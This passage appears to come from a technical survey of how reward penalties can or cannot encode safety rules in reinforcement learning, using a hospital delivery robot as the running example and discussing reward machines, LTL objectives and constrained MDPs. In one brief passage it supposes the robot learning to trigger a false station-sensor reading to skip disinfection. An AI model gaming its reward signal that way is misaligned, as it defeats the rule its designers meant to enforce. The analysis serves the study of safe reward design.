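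The argument uses the viability kernel, which is the set of all viable states. An agent can leave the kernel well before it breaks a rule. For example, suppose a ramp leading down to the ward door is too steep for the robot's brakes. At the top of the ramp, the robot has not entered the ward but can no longer avoid entering it. If the descent takes 50 steps and γ is 0.99, a penalty of M at the door lowers the value at the top by about 0.6M.

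According to *Safe Value Functions*, making states outside the kernel less attractive than states inside it is sufficient for safety. Any action that leaves the kernel is then immediately worse than one that stays, so an optimal controller never takes it. The penalty must be large enough to create this gap at the edge of the kernel, even after discounting and any rewards the agent can collect before it fails.

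The result does not cover the corner-cutting example because its condition depends on actions that lead either into the viability kernel or out of it. A cut with a tiny probability of clipping the ward lowers the expected value by only a tiny fraction of the penalty, so no clear drop in value separates safe actions from unsafe ones. The condition is also difficult to apply directly because, according to the paper, designers rarely know the kernel accurately.

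### The minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a penalty that a designer could calculate once for an environment and then use for every task in it. They consider undiscounted runs that end in either a safe or an unsafe terminal state. A policy counts as safe if, from every starting state, it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. This definition still makes sense when no policy can avoid all risk.

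Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps that a run can take, over all states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. It is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the probability of ending safely, taking for each pair the state where the difference is largest. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the minmax penalty is the smaller of R_min and

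(R_min − R_max) · D / C.

The first half of their theorem is that every optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below this number, whatever the other rewards in that range are. The formula has the same structure as the threshold (B − A)/n. The product (R_max − R_min)D is an upper bound on the return the agent could gain by taking a risk, and C takes the place of the smallest positive probability of violation. For this to work, C has to ignore pairs of equally safe policies. Taken literally, the definition makes C zero in the hospital example, because the long route and the clumsy one both avoid the ward.

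A penalty that covers every task is much larger than most tasks need. Suppose entering the ward ends the robot's run, and every policy that finishes takes at most 20 steps on average. Rewards range from −1 for an ordinary step to 19 for the last one. Without the slippery corridor, C is 1 and the minmax penalty is −400. For the actual delivery task, a reward of −1 at the ward door is enough if the robot can always reach the bed within 20 steps, because entering the ward forfeits the delivery. With the corridor, C falls to 0.001 and the minmax penalty becomes −400,000, although about −6,000 would be enough.

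This also shows that the second half of the theorem is too strong. It states that any reward above the minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards, but the delivery robot is safe with a reward of −1, which is above −400. The bound can be exact for a particular task. In a deterministic four-state example from the paper, the optimal policy changes at −2, the value the formula gives.

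Calculating C and D requires knowledge of every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The agent takes the lowest value it has estimated for any state, subtracts the highest, and uses the result as the reward for unsafe states. This amounts to setting C to 1. In the slippery corridor, that would leave out a factor of 1,000, although the penalty grows whenever an accident lowers the agent's value estimates. Their theorem covers the true minmax penalty, not this estimate.

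One test of the estimate used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the run. Over 10 training runs, failure rates stayed relatively high for a standard learning algorithm and for two constrained ones with a cost budget of zero. The standard algorithm with the learned penalty failed far less often, but its returns were somewhat lower. So a penalty can beat constrained methods in practice, even though those methods encode the rule directly. The approach covers only rules whose violation ends the run, and it treats all violations as equally bad.

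In a small grid with lava and a 25 per cent chance of a random move, the same researchers tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The theorems about optimal policies give no reason to avoid an excessive penalty, but slower learning is one.

### The smallest change that works

If excessive penalties slow learning, a designer might look for the smallest change to the reward that makes the agent follow the rule. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem. The designer lists the admissible actions in each state and then modifies the reward, possibly raising some rewards as well as lowering others. The agent adopts some deterministic policy whose return under the new reward is within ε of the best. Every policy the agent might adopt must be admissible.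 The designer also wants the new reward to stay close to the original and the agent to do well on the original task.

A solution always exists if at least one policy is admissible, so their work agrees with the positive result. However, they prove that finding the smallest change to the reward that works is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. It is also NP-hard to guarantee a change within a factor of almost √(number of states × number of actions) of the smallest. The problem is hard because there may be exponentially many admissible policies, and the size of the change needed depends on which of them the designer makes optimal.

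The problem is easy when actions don't affect the next state, because the designer can treat each state separately, lowering the rewards of high-reward inadmissible actions and raising the reward of the best admissible one. For general environments, Banihashem and colleagues give upper and lower limits on the sum of the reward change and the performance loss. Both limits grow with the gap between the best return and the best admissible return. The upper limit also divides that gap by the smallest frequency with which any deterministic policy visits a state it can reach. Rarely visited states therefore raise the upper limit, much as rare violations raise the size of the simple penalty needed.

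Keeping changes to the reward small can also have odd results. In one of their simulations, the agent had to avoid grid cells along the edge of a cliff, and one method produced a reward under which the agent moved back and forth between the starting cell and the cell below it. In another, the designer wanted to protect patches of grass, and their own search algorithm led the agent to a less rewarding goal because getting it there took a smaller change.

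The importance of the hardness result depends on why the designer wants a small change. If the reward is money paid to a contractor, every increase costs money. The hospital robot's rewards are only numbers in the training program, so the designer can use a large penalty without solving the harder problem, as long as the robot can still learn with that penalty.

### What fixed penalties did in experiments

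*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tested fixed penalties on six simulated robots learning to move. Average torque had to stay below 25 per cent to spare the motors. The penalty, subtracted from the reward at each step, was the torque multiplied by a fixed weight. The paper compared weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 with its own algorithm, which adjusts the weight during training. Each table entry gives average torque, then task reward.

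| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 100 | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 36.7%; 1,313 | 16.6%; 1,012 | 16.7%; 957 | 15.2%; 1,032 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%; 2,990 | 13.9%; −0.4 | 13.9%; −2.4 | 26.7%; 1,547 |
| Hopper | 31.5%; 2,611 | 15.7%; 866 | 14.3%; 329 | 26.0%; 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%; 617 | 28.5%; 1,152 | 30.5%; 119 | 24.3%; 606 |
| Swimmer | 30.4%; 94 | 32.8%; 17 | 2.4%; 12 | 24.0%; 73 |
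| Walker2d | 24.6%; 3,364 | 13.6%; 824 | 17.8%; 266 | 25.2%; 592 |

The same penalty weight had very different effects on different robots. With a weight of 0.1, the Ant lost less than a quarter of its reward, but the HalfCheetah stopped making progress, and the Swimmer and the Humanoid stayed above the torque cap. The smallest weight, 0.00001, didn't bring any of the six robots below the cap. With a weight of 100, the Humanoid lost most of its reward and still used more torque than it did with no penalty.

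That last result can't come from an optimal policy, because at the optimum, raising a penalty never increases the quantity it penalises. A rise suggests that training got stuck or that the measurements are noisy. Tessler and colleagues describe one way training could get stuck. Early in training the agent earns little reward, so a large penalty dominates, and the agent may settle on a poor policy that concentrates on the constraint before it has learned to do the task.

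The adjusted weight did better overall, but it met the cap strictly on three of the six robots and exceeded it by up to 1.7 points on the others. The Walker2d was already below the cap with no penalty, and earned more than five times as much reward that way. The cap applies to an average, so the experiment tests an expected-cost constraint rather than a hard one.

Trying more weights doesn't necessarily help. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, trained a simulated car to drive at a desired speed on a motorway while keeping right when there was room and changing lanes no more than twice in 10 seconds. They sampled 50 combinations of penalty weights at random and averaged 10 training runs for each. The resulting cars either drove fast but often broke the rules, or seldom broke them but drove slowly. When choosing a combination for the final comparison, the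 researchers had to exclude those that taught the car only to drive straight ahead.

The penalties in this experiment didn't match the rules very well. They penalized the car for every lane change, including the two that the rule allowed, and for every moment outside the rightmost lane, even when there was no room to move over. Some of the conflict between speed and compliance may come from this mismatch rather than from the size of the weights. The violations concern only comfort and keeping right, because a separate check removed unsafe lane changes in all the cars.

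In a simpler test by Kalweit and colleagues, an agent chose among branching paths and received a reward of minus infinity, the largest possible penalty, for reaching an unsafe state. A version that excluded unsafe actions from the learning calculation needed 25 per cent fewer samples to find the best policy with one misleading branch, and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten. An infinite penalty ranks unsafe paths below safe ones, but the agent still has to learn this path by path.

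The effect of penalties on robot joints depends heavily on exactly what the designer penalises. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, trained a simulated seven-jointed arm to move as fast as possible within its position and velocity limits. A "hard" penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a limit, while a "soft" penalty began to reduce the reward when a joint reached half its limit. They compared both with a method that lets the arm choose only from accelerations that keep it within the limits. Each network generated 1,000 test episodes.

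At 240 decisions per second, 52.7 per cent of episodes under the hard penalty contained a violation, and joints reached up to 1.56 times their maximum velocity. The soft penalty reduced the violation rate to 8 per cent, but the average speed fell to 0.51 of the maximum, compared with 0.71 under the hard penalty. The restricted arm averaged 0.91 with no violations. The pattern was the same at 20 decisions per second, with violation rates of 41.5 per cent under the hard penalty, 1.2 per cent under the soft penalty and 0 per cent for the restricted arm.

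These figures are evidence against the two penalties the researchers tried, but weaker evidence against penalties in general. The hard penalty was mild because an arm that exceeded a limit lost only its reward for that moment. A brief violation could still increase the arm's total reward if it moved faster before and after. The soft penalty discouraged fast movements that were within the limits. A large negative reward for crossing the actual limit would have tested the theory better.

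A more recent experiment suggests a weight that works in a small environment may fail in a larger one. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks. The standard reward ignored certain critical servers, so the researchers added a fixed-weight bonus for actions that protected them. On a network of 16 computers, the agents chose a protective action on about 91 per cent of steps. As the networks grew towards 61 computers, that share fell rapidly, even though the researchers lengthened training in proportion.

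Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too sparse or diluted for the agents to learn from as the number of possible states and actions grew. Adjusting the finished policy without retraining kept scores stable across all four network sizes, but lost more of the original reward. The experiment measured how often agents took good actions when given a bonus for them, so it doesn't directly test a penalty for violations. But a penalty for a rare event gives the agent an equally sparse signal, and a larger environment has more ways for that event to occur.

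## What if admissibility depends on what happened earlier?

A penalty can enforce rule (a) because every step into the ward is a violation. Under rule (b), the same step is a violation only if the robot hasn't yet visited the disinfecting station. If the state is only the robot's location, no Markov reward expresses this rule in the strong sense, however large its penalties and bonuses. The usual fix is to include in the state whether the robot has visited the station.

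### Why a reward based on location fails

The best path under rule (b) runs from the pharmacy to the junction, out to the station, back to the junction, and then through the ward to the bed. For any Markov reward, let c be the robot's total reward for the round trip from the junction to the station and back, and let D be its total reward for going straight from the junction through the ward to the bed. Both are discounted to the moment the robot leaves the junction. Taking the detour once and then going straight to the bed gives a total of c + γ²D, because the detour delays the rest of the trip by two steps.

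If the reward expresses the rule, one detour must beat going straight on. That means c + γ²D > D, or

c > (1 − γ²)D.

After the detour, the robot is back at the junction. The reward doesn't depend on earlier history, so c and D haven't changed. If the first detour raised the return, a second raises it again, and so does a third. Detouring for ever is worth c/(1 − γ²), which is then more than any finite number of detours followed by a delivery. The path with exactly one detour is therefore never the only best path, because either going straight on is at least as good or detouring for ever is better.

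With no discounting, the condition is that c is positive. Suppose the designer adds a bonus for reaching the station. The round trip takes 2 steps, so c is the bonus minus 2. With a bonus of 1, the robot goes straight into the ward. With a bonus of 3, every detour adds a point, so the robot never delivers. With a bonus of exactly 2, any number of detours, including zero, gives the same total reward, so the reward expresses the rule only in the weak sense.

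Discounting changes the threshold, but there is still no range of c that avoids both failures. If γ is 0.99, D is about 16.63, and c must exceed 0.33 for a detour to be worth more than going straight on. If c is 0.5, going straight on is worth 16.63, one detour 16.80 and endless detours 25.13.

A penalty at the ward door doesn't help, because it lowers D equally on the first and second arrival at the junction. The earlier penalty of 7 sends the robot along the long route. That route obeys rule (b), but it returns 10, while the station route returns 14. In effect, the designer has replaced rule (b) with the stricter rule (a). Giving the agent a private memory of its visit doesn't help either. The agent can then follow the one-detour path, but the reward still ranks that path below another.

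The proof depends on the robot passing the junction twice. If the station were in a separate corridor with its own door to the ward, a penalty on the direct door would be enough, because the door the robot used would show where it had been.

### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues found other tasks that no Markov reward can express. In their setting, the designer lists the acceptable policies, which are all stationary and deterministic. The reward must make every policy on the list optimal and every other policy worse.

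One of their tasks is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No reward can express this task. Suppose each move has a small chance of going in a random direction, so that any policy may pass through any cell. A reward that makes all four policies optimal then makes all four moves optimal in every cell, so a policy that keeps turning corners is optimal too. The reward can't rule that policy out because the agent's position doesn't record which direction it chose first.

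Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state, which is the exclusive-or function from logic. For example, a robot might pass two cupboards, take either gloves or bandages from each, and need to end up with both. A Markov reward assigns the values g₁ and b₁ to taking gloves or bandages at the first cupboard, and g₂ and b₂ at the second, with any discount included.

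- The two acceptable runs return g₁ + b₂ and b₁ + g₂.
- The two unacceptable runs return g₁ + g₂ and b₁ + b₂.
- Both pairs add up to g₁ + b₁ + g₂ + b₂.

If both acceptable runs returned more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum, which is impossible. If both acceptable runs are optimal, both unacceptable ones must be optimal too. The range version, which lets acceptable policies differ in value, fails for the same reason. Abel and colleagues note that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor doesn't help.

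These two results depend on requiring every acceptable policy to do well. A designer who would accept any one of them can reward moves to the right, or gloves first and bandages second. Relaxing this requirement doesn't help with rule (b), because its best policy isn't stationary.

For any finite environment with known transition probabilities, a linear program can test whether a reward exists for a given list. A linear program finds the best values for a set of numbers subject to linear equations and inequalities. It applies here because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight on each state and action is the expected discounted number of times the policy uses that pair. The test has four steps:

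1. Compute these weights for every acceptable policy.
2. Compute them also for the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value, and each fringe policy to be worse by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task, and otherwise no reward does.

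The test can ignore the other unacceptable policies because each is worth no more than some fringe policy. Any suboptimal policy can reach an optimal one through a series of single-state changes, none of which lowers its value, and a series that starts outside the list has to pass through the fringe before it enters the list. In the cupboard example, the fringe is the two unacceptable policies, and adding their two inequalities gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the test correctly finds that no reward works. The method needs rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a variant that allows only finitely many reward values is NP-hard.

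They used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. The standard environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied six features in turn, including the number of states, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed, and drew 200 random lists for each setting. Nearly every setting produced some inexpressible lists. More lists were expressible under the range version than under the equal-value version, and fewer were expressible as the differences between acceptable policies grew.

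So inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples, but the experiment doesn't measure how often a designer will meet one, because real rules are not random lists of policies. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be specific to their environments.

When a list does pass, the resulting reward can control how an agent reaches its goal. In one experiment on a small grid with a fire and slippery floors, the list contained two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, an agent following either policy moves at right angles to the direction it needs to go and relies on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly learned one of the two policies with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

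### One bit of memory

We can repair rule (b) by changing the state to the robot's location plus one bit, which is 0 at the start of a run and becomes 1 when the robot reaches the station. Rule (b) now bans any step that enters the ward while the bit is 0. An inspector who can see the bit can check each step by itself, as under rule (a).

The earlier proof no longer applies, because the junction is now two states, one with bit 0 and one with bit 1. With a penalty of M for the banned step, going straight on returns 16 − M and visiting the station first returns 14, so the station route is optimal whenever M is above 2. A second detour lowers the return by another 2, so the robot doesn't loop. With the bit in the state, choosing the penalty is the same problem as for rule (a).

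### Automata and reward machines

The bit is a very small finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of memory states and a table that gives the next memory state for each event. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attached rewards to such automata. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states U, a starting memory state, an update function δ, and a separate reward function for each memory state. A labelling function L maps each step (s, a, s′) of the environment to the events that occurred in it, such as "reached the station".

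The reward can then depend on history, but it is Markov on pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a memory state. These pairs form a new decision problem, called the product. If P(s′ | s, a) is the original transition probability, the new one is

P(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment moves as before, and the memory follows with no randomness of its own. Any policy for the product earns the same expected return as it does in the original environment with the machine running alongside. For the hospital robot with a penalty of 7, the product works like this:

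| Step | Event | Memory before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy to junction | none | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Junction to station | station | 0, 1 | −1 |
| Station to junction | none | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Junction to ward | ward | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Ward to corridor | none | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Corridor to bed | delivery | 1, 1 | +19 |
| *Violation:* junction to ward | ward | 0, 0 | −8 |

The first six steps add up to 14. The last row shows the same movement as the fourth, but it starts from a different memory state and has a different reward.

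The same construction handles the other examples. The cupboard task needs a record of what the robot took first. The same-direction task needs five memory states, one for "not yet moved" and one for each direction. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if the reward depends only on which regular expressions, from a finite list, the history matches. Regular expressions are the patterns used in text searches. A reward machine can't count without limit, so it can't base a reward on the exact number of times the robot has visited a place.

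Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, tested whether agents learn rules better when they can see the automaton's memory state. One experiment used 12 simulated tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, in which a robot must avoid hazards. All agents had the same expected-cost budget and training method, and half also received the memory state as input. These agents accumulated less cost over training on 11 of the 12 tasks. Quint and colleagues report that in 6 tasks their method was at least as good on both cost and return, and better on one. That count uses cost over the whole of training. Their figures give 4 tasks if we count violations at the end of training instead.

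This is weak evidence about history-dependent rules, because the rule in Safety Gym was not to touch a hazard. The automaton tracked how close the nearest hazard was, which the robot's sensors already measured. The extra input may have made the rule easier to learn, but the rule didn't require memory.

Their video-game experiments did use rules about sequences. One rule banned four moves in a row alternating between left and right, and another banned four in a row in the same direction. In *Breakout*, where the player moves a paddle from side to side, a small penalty and the memory input together reduced violations of the second rule from 13.6 to 0.45 per 100 steps, with no loss of score. In *Seaquest*, violations of the same rule fell from 9.7 to 2.7 per 100 steps. The comparison agents had neither the penalty nor the memory, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

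Experiments on a simulated running robot partly test this approach. With the memory input but no penalty, the robot broke the left-right rule 80.6 times per run, only slightly fewer than the unmodified agent's 82.8. Raising the penalty reduced violations to 16.7, but the task reward fell from 1,459 to 639. At an intermediate setting, the reward rose to 2,524 with 62.3 violations. Memory makes it possible to state the rule as a ban on steps, but the penalty must still outweigh the gain from breaking it.

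Quint and colleagues also used the automaton to replace any action that would complete a violation. Violations in the video games fell to zero whenever this replacement was active during testing. When they used it only in training, violations often returned. In *Space Invaders*, an agent trained this way broke the four-moves rule 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 times for an agent trained without it.

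### A budget for each run

Some rules allow a limited number of violations. Suppose the hospital permits at most two noisy steps per run. The robot passes through five corridors, and in each one it can save time by hurrying noisily if the floor is clear. Whether the floor is clear is random, and the robot finds out when it arrives. If every hurried corridor saves the same amount of time, the best policy is to hurry through the first two clear corridors and then stop hurrying.

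Under this policy, if the third corridor is clear, the robot hurries when it has made at most one noisy step and doesn't when it has made two. A state with only the location and the condition of the floor is the same in both cases, so under a Markov reward, hurrying has the same advantage or disadvantage in both. If the best policy is optimal, hurrying and not hurrying must therefore be equally good, so a policy under which the robot makes a third noisy step is also optimal.

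A designer might instead try to make the penalty rise steeply with the total, for example by charging the square of the number of noisy steps, so that three cost 9 and not 3. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards can't do this in general. Let G₁ and G₂ be the discounted returns from two Markov rewards, with γ at least 0.5. If the two returns rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

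G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b > 0.

The designer can rescale the total or add a constant to it, which is called an affine transformation, but can't apply a nonlinear function to it. This is because a Markov reward adds up contributions from single steps, and the contribution of a noisy step can't depend on how many noisy steps came before.

The theorem also rules out economists' standard formulas for risk aversion, since whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned. It doesn't cover a pure cap, under which one noisy step counts the same as none, because a cap doesn't keep the original ranking, but the corridor argument covers that case. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem requires γ ≥ 0.5, but γ is almost always higher in practice.

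Skalse and Abate point out an exception to the theorem, which considers every sequence of states and actions, including those that can't occur in a given environment. If the environment branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, and rewards stop at the ends of the branches, a designer can transform the return in any way. In a tree, the state already records the whole history. They advise against relying on this, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward might not work in another one.

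Adding memory provides the record without requiring a tree. For the noise rule, the memory stores the remaining budget, which starts at 2 and falls by 1 with each noisy step. A noisy step taken when the budget is 0 is a violation, and a penalty can apply to that step alone. This needs only three copies of the map, one for each budget value. If the budget were measured in seconds of noise, the stored variable would be continuous, and the agent would need a learning method that handles continuous states.

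### The price of memory and the events it misses

Memory can become very large. If the robot had to visit ten stations in any order before entering the ward, the state would need ten bits of memory, which makes 1,024 copies of the map. The same happens when many small rules apply at once, because the numbers of memory states for each rule multiply. An agent that learned about each copy separately would need far more experience.

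Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the learning algorithm access to the machine. After each real step, the algorithm can compute what the reward and next memory state would have been from every other memory state, and learn from all of these cases at once. In their experiments, this and related methods sped up learning. But an agent still has to store or approximate a policy for the whole product.

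The memory is also accurate only if the agent detects the relevant events correctly, as reward machines assume it can. If the station's sensor sometimes registers the robot as it passes the junction, the bit becomes 1 too early, and the robot can enter the ward without disinfecting or incurring a penalty. More training may make this worse, because the robot saves two steps if it learns to trigger the false reading. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) is one of several works on reward machines whose event labels may be wrong. If the agent can't detect an event at all, even a complete record of its observations may not show whether a step is admissible.

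### Rules about the unbounded future

Designers often write history-dependent rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing infinite sequences. It has operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "at the next step" (X) and "until" (U). Rule (a) is G ¬ward, which means the robot is always outside the ward. Rule (b) is (¬ward U station) ∨ G ¬ward, which means the robot stays out of the ward until it reaches the station, or stays out forever. The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that its path satisfies the formula.

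Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an agent can learn such an objective with a guarantee. The guarantee, a standard one in learning theory, is that the algorithm will with high probability produce a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that the designer can calculate in advance from the size of the environment and the accuracy required. They prove that this is possible if and only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a path satisfies the formula. Neither "Eventually reach the bed" nor "Never enter the ward" qualifies, because a robot that hasn't reached the bed may still arrive later, and one that has stayed out of the ward may still go in.

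Two environments that look alike illustrate the result. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. In the first environment, one action leads to a good state h with probability p, the other leads to a bad state q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. An agent that knows which environment it is in can keep choosing the right action and is certain to reach h eventually. An agent that doesn't know can't tell which action is right until it sees a transition out of g, and the chance of seeing one within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a billion, a million steps give a chance of about 0.1 per cent. For any fixed number of samples, p can be so small that the agent will probably see no such transition and have to guess.

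This limit concerns learning rather than expression. A sufficient penalty for "never enter q" exists in each of the two environments, but no fixed number of samples guarantees that the agent will learn which action to avoid. Discounting avoids the problem by giving little weight to the distant future. If p is tiny, the agent will probably leave g so late that the choice hardly affects its discounted return. A guarantee about that return then gives little assurance that the agent will never enter q.

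Yang and colleagues list several ways around their result. The designer can use rules with a deadline, make assumptions about the environment, accept a confidence interval that may turn out to be uninformative, or change the objective. A deadline is natural for the hospital robot. If every run ends within 100 steps, we can tell by then whether the robot obeyed rule (b), and the result no longer applies.

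Some rules about the unbounded future have no best admissible policy for a reward to single out. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) studies hard constraints from a class that includes all LTL formulas. The goal is the highest discounted reward among policies that satisfy the rule with probability 1. A best policy exists for rules that only forbid certain states, and optimizing a modified reward can find it, as with rule (a), but one may not exist for "eventually" rules.

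Their example fits a robot that can either make another delivery round or return to its dock permanently. The rule is that it must eventually dock. Each round takes two steps and gives a reward of 1 at the midpoint, and docking gives none. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is 0.90 for one round, 4.16 for ten and 4.67 for twenty. Another round always increases the total, so no finite number of rounds is optimal. The total approaches 4.74 but reaches it only if the robot never docks, which breaks the rule.

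Zeitler and colleagues therefore aim for a policy within ε of the best possible value, and show that an ordinary reward is enough to find one if the state includes a step counter. Suppose the robot must keep returning to a certain place forever. After an initial period, each visit to that place has a small chance of moving the robot to a "success" copy of the environment. The robot incurs a penalty if it hasn't reached this copy when the counter hits its limit. Policies that keep returning are almost certain to reach the copy in time, while those that may stop returning have a definite chance of failing, so a large enough penalty separates the two groups.

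The result covers policies that ignore the counter after a set number of steps. It doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because the right counter limit and penalty depend on the smallest probabilities of certain paths in the environment. A designer who doesn't know these probabilities can't calculate the limit and penalty.

In their experiments, simulated aircraft followed a leader and had to reach a target region by a deadline without coming too close to the leader. The agents received the elapsed time as an input and earned a reward for using an experimental controller, which conflicted with the rule. They incurred a penalty, set to outweigh all possible rewards even after discounting, if the aircraft got too close or failed to reach the target in time. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the whole rule for three kinds of training, including constrained policy optimisation,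 a method that treats violations as a separate cost.

| Scenario | Penalty for unsafe distance only | Penalty for the whole rule | Constrained policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One follower | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| One follower, with obstacles | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Two followers sharing a target region | 0 | 100 | 12 |

The penalty for the whole rule reduced the reward from 78 to 53 per cent of the maximum in the first scenario, from 94 to 89 in the second, and from 99 to 59 in the third. The constrained method had only about a quarter as much training, so the comparison is uneven. The perfect scores also belong to the most successful policies found during training, and the training curves average over 100 random starts. Even 100 successes in 100 new runs would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 3 per cent, which a hard constraint doesn't allow.

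## Can one reward express a cap on frequency or a strict priority?

One bit of memory turned rule (b) into a ban on certain steps, which a penalty can enforce. That approach fails for rule (c), which lets the robot enter the ward on at most 1 run in 20, because even a complete record of the current run doesn't show whether an entry would exceed the limit. The best policy under this rule takes the short route on 5 per cent of runs, and no reward for a single run makes it the only optimal policy. Under a strict priority, no gain in delivery can make up for any extra risk of entering the ward. No single reward ranks all policies in the order this priority requires, but a large penalty often produces the right behaviour.

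### Why no penalty produces 5 per cent

Suppose the robot takes the short route with probability p and the long route otherwise, and the reward subtracts a penalty M for each entry. The expected return is

p(16 − M) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 + (6 − M)p.

This is a straight line in p. It slopes upwards if M is below 6 and downwards if M is above 6, so its highest point is at one end unless the line is flat.

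| Penalty per entry | Never enters | Enters on 5% of runs | Always enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10.05 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 9.95 | 9 |

At a penalty of 6, the 5 per cent policy ties with every other mixture of the two routes, so the reward expresses rule (c) only in the weak sense. At 7, the robot obeys the rule but never uses its allowance, so before penalties it scores 0.3 points less per run than the 5 per cent policy. That loss is small, but it would be 3 points if the hospital allowed entry on half of all runs. The behaviour is also very sensitive to errors. At a penalty of 6.5, the robot never enters the ward, but if the long route is one step longer than the designer thought, it enters every time.

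Adding other reward terms doesn't help. Under any reward, the short and long routes each have an expected return, and the expected return of a mixture of the two lies between them. This is true even if the reward depends on the complete history of the run, so adding memory, which fixed rule (b), doesn't work here.

A fixed penalty can express a cap if a deterministic policy is the best one the cap allows. The slippery corridor returns as much as the ward route before penalties, and its entry rate of 1 run in 1,000 is far below the 5 per cent cap. Any penalty between 0 and 6,000 makes the corridor the single best route, so in that building the reward expresses rule (c) in the strong sense.

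### Policies as points in a polytope

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why caps cause this trouble in finite environments generally, drawing largely on Eitan Altman's book about constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). In a CMDP, the agent maximises one expected return while keeping one or more others above set thresholds.

A policy's value is linear in x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. These are the same weights that Abel and colleagues use in their linear program.

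Not every list of frequencies is possible. The numbers can't be negative, and each visit to a state must either start a run or follow from an earlier step:

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. These linear conditions define a polytope, which is a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies.

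A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. If it also reaches the maximum elsewhere, it does so along a whole edge or face, including the corners. A reward can therefore never make a randomising policy better than every deterministic one.

A cap on expected cost is linear too, so it cuts off part of the polytope. This creates new corners where the cut crosses the old edges, and the best remaining point may be one of them. A new corner partway along an old edge corresponds to a policy that randomises. For the hospital robot, the short and long routes are two corners joined by an edge, and rule (c) cuts that edge at the 5 per cent point.

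The polytope also shows that the agent doesn't need memory to act optimally under such a cap. A stationary policy can replace any policy that uses the past. It randomises among the actions in each state in the same overall proportions, so it has the same frequencies and the same expected rewards and costs. By a result in Altman's book, if the constraints can be met, a problem with n constraints has an optimal stationary policy that randomises in at most n states. The hospital robot has one constraint and needs to randomise only where the two routes split.

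### A best action that depends on the starting point

A cap can also make the best action in a state depend on how often runs begin there, whereas with a single reward, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state.

Szepesvári shows this with two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay or move right, and in the right state it can only stay. Moving right earns 1 on the main reward but −1 on the constrained one, while being in the right state earns 1 on both. The expected constrained reward must be at least 0, and only the first step counts.

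If half of all runs start on the left, the runs that start on the right provide enough constrained reward for the agent to always move. If 80 per cent start on the left, the agent may move on only a quarter of those runs, and if every run starts on the left, it must always stay. At 51 per cent, the best policy moves on about 96 per cent of the runs that start on the left, but a deterministic policy that meets the constraint can never move on them. The performance lost by ruling out randomisation can therefore be almost as large as the gap between the best and worst policies.

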